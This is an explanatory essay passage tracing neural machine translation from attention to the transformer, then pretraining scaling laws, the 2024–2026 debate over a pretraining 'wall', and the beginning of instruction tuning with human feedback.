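Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed the handicap by keeping a separate vector for every source word. Their model works as follows:

1. The encoder reads the sentence in both directions and produces a vector h_j for each source word j, which describes the word and its surroundings.
2. Before writing word i of the translation, the decoder scores every source word: e_ij = a(s_(i-1), h_j). Here s_(i-1) is the decoder's hidden state, and a is a small network that trains along with the rest.
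3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik).
4. The decoder computes the weighted average c_i = Σ_j α_ij · h_j and uses it, together with its hidden state and the last word it wrote, to choose the next word.

The training data did not mark which words correspond. The network learned the correspondences because they improved its translations. When it translated "the man" as "l'homme", for instance, it put weight on both English words while producing the article, since the form of the French article depends on the noun.

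In networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8, and quality no longer fell on long sentences. Longer training raised the score to 28.5, still below the 30.6 of Sutskever's single network, which had no attention but more layers and a much larger vocabulary. On sentences with no unknown words, the attention network scored 36.2 and the phrase-based program 35.6.

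*Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) showed that attention added 2.8 BLEU on English-German to a stronger network, one that already used reversed input and dropout. An ensemble of eight networks reached 23.0, compared with 20.7 for the best phrase-based program of 2014.

### The transformer

These systems added attention to a recurrent network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the recurrent network and kept attention. Its design, the transformer, uses attention to connect the translation to the source. It also uses attention to connect the words within each sentence to one another, which is called self-attention.

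For every word, a self-attention layer multiplies the word's vector by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the keys of all the words, and the closeness of each match determines how much of that word's value goes into the result. With one row per word in the matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK^T / √d) V

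K^T is K with its rows and columns swapped, and d is the length of each query and key. Take the sentence "cats sleep soundly", with d = 4, and suppose that the query for "sleep" is (1, 1, 1, 1):

| | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| sleep | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
| soundly | (1, 0, -1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (10, 10) |

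The weights are e², e¹ and e⁰ (7.39, 2.72 and 1), each divided by their sum. The weighted sum of the values is (7.6, 3.3). This is the new vector for "sleep", and it consists mostly of information from "cats".

Dividing by √d mattered more in real networks, where d was 64. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot products have a variance of 64 and a typical size of 8. Two scores that differ by 8 get weights in a ratio of about 3,000 to 1. One word then takes nearly all the weight, so small adjustments hardly change the result and training slows down. Dividing by 8 gives the scores a typical size of 1.

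Each layer runs several such calculations in parallel, with separate matrices. The standard network runs eight, and a version with one scored 0.9 BLEU lower. Because the attention formula ignores word order, the transformer also adds a pattern of sines and cosines to each word's vector to mark its position. The rest of the design, including ReLUs, dropout and residual connections, is familiar from image networks.

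### Why dropping recurrence sped up training

A recurrent layer computes each hidden state from the previous one, so a 50-word sentence takes 50 sequential steps, however many processors are free. In self-attention, no word's result depends on another word's result from the same layer, so a GPU can compute all 50 at once. This also works for the decoder during training, because the correct translation is available from the start. The decoder sets the attention scores of later words to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight, and learns to predict every word of the translation in parallel. After training, it must still generate translations one word at a time.

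Self-attention compares every pair of words, so for a sentence of n words and vectors of length d, the work per layer grows as n²d, compared with nd² for recurrence. With 50 words and vectors of length 512, self-attention needs roughly 1.3 million operations and recurrence needs 13 million. With 5,000 words, self-attention needs about ten times as many operations as recurrence, which later revived interest in recurrent networks.

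### The record from 2014 to 2018

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) described a recurrent network with attention and eight layers each in the encoder and decoder. Training a basic English-French version took about six days on 96 GPUs. In May 2017, *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* introduced ConvS2S, which replaced recurrence with convolution along the sentence and slightly outscored Google's single networks. The transformer followed in June, and its larger version took three and a half days to train on eight GPUs.

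*Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Edunov and colleagues, 2018) refined the training and left the design nearly unchanged. It used lower-precision arithmetic and processed about 400,000 word pieces, instead of 25,000, before each weight update. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) then added a large amount of new training text.

| System | Date | English-German | English-French | Reported training cost |
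|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best phrase-based | 2014 | 20.7 | 37.0 | |
| Five LSTMs, no attention | Sept 2014 | | 34.8 | 10 days on 8 GPUs each |
| Eight networks with attention | Aug 2015 | 23.0 | | |
| Google, single network | Sept 2016 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ and 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations |
| Google, ensemble of eight | Sept 2016 | 26.3 | 41.2 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ and 1.1 × 10²¹ operations |
| ConvS2S | May 2017 | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ and 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations |
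| Transformer | June 2017 | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations each |
| Ott and colleagues | June 2018 | 29.3 | 43.2 | 85 minutes and 8.5 hours on 128 GPUs |
| With back-translation | Aug 2018 | 35.0 | 45.6 | 22.5 and 27.7 hours on 128 GPUs |

Where a row gives two costs, the first is for English-German. The operation counts are estimates by Vaswani and colleagues.

Differences of less than a point mean little. Vaswani and colleagues give the transformer's English-French score as 41.8 in one place and 41.0 in another. Scores also depend on how the scoring script splits text into words. With a standardised script, Ott and colleagues' results drop to 28.6 for English-German and 41.4 for English-French. The transformer's English-German training data also came from WMT's 2016 collection rather than the 2014 one.

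Progress on English-German slowed after the transformer. The best score for a single network had risen from about 21 in August 2015 to 28.4 in June 2017, or about four points a year. Over the next year, networks trained only on WMT's human translations improved on that by 0.9 points. English-French scores show no similar slowdown, since Ott and colleagues beat the transformer by 1.4 points, or by 2.2 if the transformer's correct score is 41.0.

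The jump to 35.0 came from more training data. Back-translation uses a German-English network to translate ordinary German text into English, then trains an English-German network on the resulting pairs. The English is imperfect, but the German, which the network learns to write, was written by people. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* applied this method to 226 million German news sentences.

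BLEU may be a poor guide to how much back-translation helped. WMT's English-to-German test sets at the time included sentences first written in German, with their English translations used as the source. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019) found that the BLEU gains of Facebook's back-translation system on WMT's 2018 test came mostly from these sentences, and that many rivals scored higher than it did on sentences first written in English. But human judges ranked Facebook's system first in that year's contest.

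### The dispute over human parity

Google's team had already seen BLEU and human judgement diverge. Further training with reinforcement learning raised the English-French ensemble from 40.4 to 41.2 BLEU, but bilingual judges' average rating of its translations, on a scale of 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44. The reference translations averaged 4.82 and the phrase-based program 3.87.

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched professional translators. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers rated single sentences from 0 to 100, and the system, which combined several networks based on the transformer, met the definition. Hassan and colleagues cautioned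 that the result might not hold for other languages or subjects. The definition is lenient, because a small or noisy test is less likely to find a significant difference.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare the same system's output with a human translation, either one sentence or one whole article at a time. When the translators judged which version of a sentence better expressed the Chinese, they chose the human one 86 times and the machine's 103 times, a difference that chance could explain. For whole articles, they chose the human version 104 times and the machine's 74 times, a statistically significant difference. When they judged only the quality of the English, they preferred the human version for both sentences and articles.

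Some machine translation mistakes were visible only when people read whole articles instead of single sentences. In one article, the human translator always called a new app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine used three different names, including "Twitter Move Car". The machine translated each sentence separately, so it couldn't keep names consistent.

The raters often disagreed, and the study differed from Microsoft's in its raters and question as well as text length. Its comparison of sentences with articles is still informative, because the same pool of professionals answered the same question about both. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) separately found several problems with Microsoft's test data. Single-sentence tests were evidently becoming less able to distinguish good systems from professional translators before the systems had caught up, much as had happened with ImageNet's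 labels.

### Recurrent networks after the transformer

Much of the transformer's lead came from training techniques that also worked for rival architectures. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018) applied them to a recurrent network similar to Google's and made several changes to its layers. The new network, RNMT+, scored 28.5 on English-German and 41.0 on English-French. The large transformer scored 27.9 and 40.7 under the same conditions, which were slightly stricter than those of Vaswani and colleagues. Google's 2016 network had scored 24.7 on English-German, so better techniques and layers had added nearly four points to the score of a recurrent network.

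RNMT+ needed more hardware than the transformer because it was recurrent. It used slightly fewer operations per sentence but processed only 30 training examples a second on each GPU, compared with the transformer's 50, so Chen and colleagues gave it twice as many GPUs to keep training times similar. Models that combined parts of the two scored higher than either, reaching up to 28.8 BLEU on English to German and 41.7 on English to French. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that virtually all entries in WMT's 2018 news translation contest used the transformer.

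The transformer's advantage in quality was clearer on longer texts. In 2020, in the paper that popularised scaling laws, Jared Kaplan and colleagues compared how well LSTMs and transformers predicted the next word. LSTMs did about as well near the start of a passage but stopped improving after roughly 100 words or word pieces, while transformers kept improving with more context. Translation tests were unlikely to reveal this difference because they used single short sentences.

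Later recurrent networks regained parallel training by simplifying the recurrence. Suppose that h_t = a_t · h_(t-1) + b_t, where a_t and b_t depend only on the current word. Two steps then combine into one of the same form:

h_2 = (a_2 · a_1) · h_0 + (a_2 · b_1 + b_2)

A GPU can process 1,024 words in about ten rounds by combining neighbouring steps in pairs, then combining those pairs, and so on. Mamba, a recurrent design from late 2023, relies on a recurrence that can be computed this way. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) obtained one by removing the previous hidden state from an LSTM's gates, and xLSTM (2024), an updated LSTM, makes a similar change in some of its layers.

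The two families also overlap. Linear attention replaces the exponential in softmax with a product, φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a fixed function, so the network can keep everything it needs from earlier words as a running total. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that such a layer is a recurrent network whose hidden state has d² + d numbers, or 4,160 when d is 64, however long the text is.

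A fixed-size state brings back the problem of 2014. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes this state as a memory bottleneck that limits a model's ability to retrieve particular facts from far back in a text. Many recent models therefore combine fixed-state layers with attention layers. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that only a minority of layers in Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K3 use full attention. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) cites a controlled comparison of models with eight billion weights, in which a hybrid with a small share of attention layers beat both pure designs. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) adds that mixing makes the finished model more efficient to run and can also make pretraining more efficient.

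### A separate curve or the start of the next one

Neural translation had its own method and its own measure of success, but it is less clear that it had its own resource to scale. The supply of good human translations did not grow along with the networks. Ott and colleagues added about 140 million sentence pairs from the web and gained only 0.5 BLEU on English-German, while losing 1.1 on English-French. Ordinary untranslated text, used through back-translation, helped far more, and laboratories would soon pretrain transformers on the same kind of text.

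The transformer also worked outside translation. Vaswani and colleagues trained one to analyse the grammar of English sentences, and with little tuning it beat most specialised systems. The recurrent attention models of 2014 to 2017 are best seen as a short S-curve of their own, with the transformer as its high point and the foundation of the next one.

### Dates for this curve

The precursor was Bahdanau and colleagues' attention model of September 2014, although Sutskever and colleagues credit Alex Graves with an earlier attention mechanism for other tasks. Attention took off in machine translation in August 2015, when an ensemble of models that used it clearly beat the best phrase-based program on English-German. Within about a year, Google, Baidu and the translation company Systran had built large systems of this type.

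Saturation is much harder to date. The best candidate is June 2017, but only for English-German networks trained on WMT's human translations. English-French scores kept rising, back-translation brought large gains in 2018, and professional translators could still tell machine-translated articles from human-translated ones.

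## 2018 onward: pretraining ever larger transformers

Pretraining, like back-translation, uses ordinary text. It needs no labels, so a laboratory can scale it up by collecting more text and buying more compute. Developers then adapt the pretrained model to particular tasks.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The text itself supplies the right answer. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of "I really like chocolate": show the model the first three words, then look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Training raises such probabilities by minimising the loss, which is the average of their negative logarithms:

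L = -(1/n) · Σ ln p_i

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th of n tokens. If three successive tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, their losses would be 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, with an average of 1.07. This average, L, is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^L, here 2.9, so the model's uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among three equally likely tokens.

Predicting text well requires more than grammar. For instance, being able to do a sum helps a model predict the last line of its working. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a token to which the model assigns probability p takes -log₂ p bits to store, so better predictions make smaller files. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers progress on compression the key to understanding progress in AI.

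The loss cannot reach zero on real text because most sentences could continue in several ways. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the text, which measures this uncertainty.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. It was the decoder half of a transformer, had 117 million weights, and learned to predict the next token in about 7,000 books. OpenAI then trained it further on labelled examples for each task, a step called fine-tuning. *GPT-1*, an online commentary on the original paper, reports that the model achieved the best result on 9 of 12 tasks and raised accuracy at picking the right ending for a short story from 77.6% to 86.5%.

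Google's BERT overtook OpenAI's GPT four months after GPT's release. BERT learned to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, so it could use the words on both sides. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported the best results to date on eleven tasks, and raised the score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, by 7.7 points to 80.5%. But because BERT relied on the words on both sides, it was badly suited to writing text, and it still needed fine-tuning for each task.

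In February 2019, OpenAI used GPT-2 to attempt language tasks without fine-tuning. The model had 1.5 billion weights and learned from 40 gigabytes of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. To summarize an article, for example, the researchers added "TL;DR:" at the end and let the model continue. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) reported that larger models generally did better on several such tasks, though most results were still too poor for practical use.

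GPT-3 followed in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) described eight models with 125 million to 175 billion weights, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Users could put a few solved examples in front of a new problem, and the model would often continue the pattern, with no change to its weights. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and it rose faster when the prompt included examples. GPT-3 beat the best specially built systems on some tasks but not on others, including a harder successor to GLUE.

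| Model | Date | Weights | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | about 7,000 books |
| BERT, larger version | Oct 2018 | 340 million | 3.3 billion words |
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 gigabytes |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens |
| Gopher | Dec 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion tokens |
| Chinchilla | Mar 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens |

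### The power laws of 2020

A few months before GPT-3, OpenAI researchers had worked out how much a larger model should help. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in the number of weights N, the number of tokens D and the compute C, as long as the other quantities were not holding the model back:

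L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

C is in petaflop-days, of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^(-0.076), or 0.95. Using ten times as much compute multiplies it by 0.89. The network's design mattered much less. With the number of weights fixed, Kaplan and colleagues could make a network 40 times wider relative to its depth and hardly affect the loss. Most of the effort in image recognition after 2012 had gone into such design choices.

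They recommended that a laboratory with ten times more compute train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict the exponents, since doubling the text reduces the loss more than doubling the weights does. The recommendation comes from another of their formulas, in which the extra loss from stopping training early shrinks quickly as the number of training steps grows. It therefore seemed better to stop early and use the compute for a larger model.

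These power laws predict that loss keeps falling towards zero, so they cannot hold for ever, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged. They estimated that the laws would break down at about 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion weights and a trillion tokens, where the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. They conjectured that transformers would reach their best possible performance there, at a loss of about 1.7, but warned that the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

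GPT-3 took more than a third of the compute at that conjectured limit. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so GPT-3's 175 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens required about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, or 3,600 petaflop-days. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3.1 with more than forty times the compute at the limit, and still used a scaling law to choose the model's size.

### A formula with a floor

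Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that weights and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, so ten times more compute should go to a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on 3.2 times more text. Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different conclusion, partly because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights and shrinks over the course of a run. They had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, so the losses they measured partway through were too high. Most of their models were also much smaller.

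To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but used a quarter of the weights and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests and scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points higher. It also took less compute to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

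E is the lowest possible loss. The second term is the added loss from having a finite number of weights, and the third is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text.

Their fitted constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points at Epoch AI by reading the position and colour of each dot in a published chart, then repeated the fit:

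| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed that the fit was poor because the team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early. Rounding in the published paper made the fit worse. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should have about 70 tokens per weight, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used. The original margin of error was also implausibly narrow, since it would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with a more precise method and found a range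 more than forty times wider than the published one, but it supported the same advice to scale weights and text together.

### What ten times more compute buys

With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's 70 billion weights contribute 482.01 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 = 0.082 to the loss, and its 1.4 trillion tokens contribute 2085.43 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 0.075. Adding the floor of 1.817 gives 1.974. With ten times more compute, split equally, both numbers grow by √10, and the penalties fall to 0.055 and 0.049:

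| Compute | Weights | Tokens | Loss | Distance to floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.046 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than 3% but removes a third of the distance to the floor, and each later one removes a third of what remains. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that this distance might be the better measure, and that a small reduction in it could mean a large improvement in what a model can do. The team behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 later took the same view, according to a report by Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs.

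The lower rows are uncertain because nobody knows the floor exactly. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, which is two-thirds of the remaining distance in the last row. Their correction raised the estimated floor by 0.12 and cut Chinchilla's estimated distance from it by nearly a third. The floor also depends on the kind of text and how it is split into tokens.

OpenAI gave the formula a harder test with GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI didn't publish the model's size, but according to its technical report, it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law plus a constant to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

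### Why the loss does not follow an S-curve

When a laboratory splits compute well, the formula reduces to:

L(C) = E + k · C^(-γ)

With the corrected constants, γ is about 0.18. A curve's second derivative must be zero at an inflection point, but here it is γ(γ + 1)k · C^(-γ-2), which is positive for every C. The curve is steepest at the start and flattens from there. It has no inflection point when plotted against the logarithm of compute either. If x = ln C, the distance to the floor is k · e^(-γx), whose second derivative is also positive everywhere.

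Pretraining loss therefore has a floor, which corresponds to the ceiling of an S-curve, but it has no slow start, no moment of fastest improvement and no natural date of saturation. Each doubling of compute lowers the loss by less than the previous one did, but closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the floor.

The trend in loss is easy to mistake for an S-curve. Laboratories have increased their compute roughly exponentially, so the loss approaches its floor exponentially over time, just as a logistic curve approaches its ceiling. Someone who saw only the later data could not tell the two apart.

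A power law also describes only the range that researchers have measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local empirical model and notes that the slope can differ between ranges. A recent series of runs may show such a change. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports the losses on private code of four models trained with roughly 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations. The losses were 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte. A power law through the first three would put the fourth at about 0.185. The last increase in compute reduced the loss less than half as much as the one before it, both on this test set and on Magic's two others. Uneven spacing between the runs may explain part of this, and four points can't establish a new slope.

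### Where the S-shapes come from

Benchmark scores can follow an S-curve while the loss does not. Suppose that a test question has a ten-token answer, and that the model must get every token right. If its average loss on those tokens is ℓ, the probability of the whole answer is e^(-10ℓ). Now let ℓ halve with each step up in scale:

| Loss per token | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
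| Chance of a correct answer | 2% | 14% | 37% | 61% | 78% | 88% |

The loss follows a power law in compute, but the score is exactly a Gompertz curve in the logarithm of compute, with its inflection point at a score of 37%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a similar argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), after other researchers had described abilities that seemed to appear suddenly at a certain model size. Smooth progress can therefore produce a sudden jump in a score, but this doesn't predict the scale at which a given skill will appear.

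Progress can also slow over time while the power law still holds. Closing each further third of the remaining distance takes ten times the resources of the last, so progress slows when money, chips or text runs short.

### How much text there is

Text is the hardest pretraining input to buy more of. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing as they had, developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

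The stock of 300 trillion tokens is about 210 times the 1.4 trillion used to train Chinchilla. Under Hoffmann's rule, text grows with the square root of compute, so using the whole stock would take roughly 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute. But developers often use much more text than the rule recommends, because a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run. Meta trained its smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per weight. Villalobos and colleagues expected this practice to exhaust the stock sooner.

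The limit is soft. Hoffmann's formula assumes that every token is new, and *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) treats limited data as a separate case with its own laws. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as having fresh text, though further repetition soon stopped helping. Developers can also use images, private text or text written by other models, all of which the estimate of 300 trillion tokens leaves out.

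### The wall of late 2024

In November 2024 several news outlets reported that scaling up pretraining was yielding smaller gains. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

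The following month Sutskever accepted an award for his 2014 translation paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He told the audience that pretraining as they knew it would end. He said compute kept growing but data did not, because "we have but one internet", and compared data to a fossil fuel. He had earlier been more optimistic, telling Patel that the data situation was "still quite good", as the newsletter Understanding AI recalled. In January 2025 *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned lawmakers that their planned AI rules assumed ever larger pretraining runs, just as evidence was growing that the approach might be reaching its limits.

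Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model so far. Altman said in advance that it would not "crush benchmarks". It scored 71% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, scored 54%, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 80%. GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token, and OpenAI soon began withdrawing developers' access to it. When it announced GPT-4.5, OpenAI described pretraining and reasoning as complementary ways to improve models.

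An unchanged power law would have produced much the same disappointment, even though this record looks like saturation. By Karpathy's rule of thumb, each increase of 0.5 in OpenAI's version numbers took about ten times more pretraining compute, so compute grew a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but only tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If each tenfold increase removes a third of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor, the second improvement should have been about a quarter as large as the first. The press reports relied mostly on unnamed insiders and gave no losses, so outsiders could not check whether GPT-4.5 had fallen short of the power law or only of people's hopes.

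Another explanation is a shortage of chips. *AI in 2025*, a review by a LessWrong contributor, argued that laboratories did not have enough chips to scale up both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and that most of the chips then available for inference could not handle much larger models.

### Pretraining after the wall

Google was the first to contradict the idea of a wall with a major new model. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited better pretraining and better training afterwards. He called the improvement over Gemini 2.5 "as big as we've ever seen" and said he saw no walls ahead. Vinyals had a stake in the product, and he did not publish loss figures or say how much of the improvement came from scale. That same month, Sutskever told Patel that the age of scaling had ended.

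Claude Mythos, which Anthropic made available to selected organisations in April 2026, seemed a clearer case for scale. Anthropic did not publish its size but charged about five times more for it than for its previous top model. Some observers inferred that the model was about five times larger, but price is a poor guide to a model's size and an even worse guide to its training compute.

Better evidence came in November 2026, when Pachocki released the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. The losses were measured on OpenAI code kept out of the training data, before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. At those rates, the loss fell more in the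 nine months to November 2026 than in the previous three years.

The figures support part of the 2024 story. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

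They also change the interpretation of GPT-4.5. Its loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than a year later. Scaling up had therefore given OpenAI a much better predictor of text, as the power law implied. OpenAI then went back to base models with higher losses, which suggests GPT-4.5's main problem was its cost, at a time when reinforcement learning offered cheaper gains.

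OpenAI acknowledges that the chart's held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but raises another possible problem. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which affects the loss per token. A passage with a total loss of 30 has a loss of 1.5 per token if it is cut into 20 tokens, but 1.0 if it is cut into 30. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) notes that for the same reason OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses are not directly comparable. But OpenAI made the change in 2024, so it alone cannot explain an acceleration in 2026.

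A more serious limitation is that the horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Judging from dates alone, the losses could have stayed flat because OpenAI held its compute steady or because extra compute had stopped helping, and the steep drop in 2026 could have come from larger runs, better text or better methods. GPT-4.5 is the best evidence that compute still helped during the flat years.

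Other statements from the second half of 2026 also indicate that pretraining is improving. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published a chart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) showing that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of the model, credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's code reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. A loss of 0.69 means that a model gives the correct next token a probability of one half on average (geometric mean).

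Pretraining is no longer the only major source of progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores rose about half as fast (plausibly 35% to 75%) as at the frontier of open models. The other half of the frontier's progress accompanied lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

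By December 2026, the prediction that pretraining had hit a lasting wall had proved wrong. Progress in OpenAI's base models did slow from 2023 to 2025, but the slowdown ended. The finite supply of text has not yet stopped the loss from falling.

### Dates for this curve

The precursor was *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (Dai and Le, 2015), which trained a recurrent network to predict the next word and then fine-tuned it for other tasks. GPT-1 applied the idea to a transformer in June 2018. The approach took off with BERT in October 2018, which beat the previous best results on a shared benchmark. Many of the strongest systems of the following year were revisions of BERT. Amodei, Karpathy and Sutskever date the start of the period to 2020.

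Pretraining has no saturation date as of December 2026. The best candidate was March 2023, because OpenAI's losses changed little for almost three years after GPT-4. But losses fell in 2026, so the slowdown was temporary.

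## 2017 to 2024: instruction tuning with human feedback

A pretrained model continues text, which is often not what its user wants. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3 for a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story requests. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options. Both outputs would look normal on a web page. Instruction tuning with human feedback trains a pretrained model further, on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, so that it carries out the user's request.

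### The method, step by step

The standard version comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who applied it to GPT-3 at OpenAI and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and went through four steps:

1. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which contractors had also written. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples.
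2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.
3. A second network, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to give any answer a score, called its reward.
4. The fine-tuned model answered another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. People did not rate these answers.

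The reward model relies on a statistical model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(-(r_A - r_B)))

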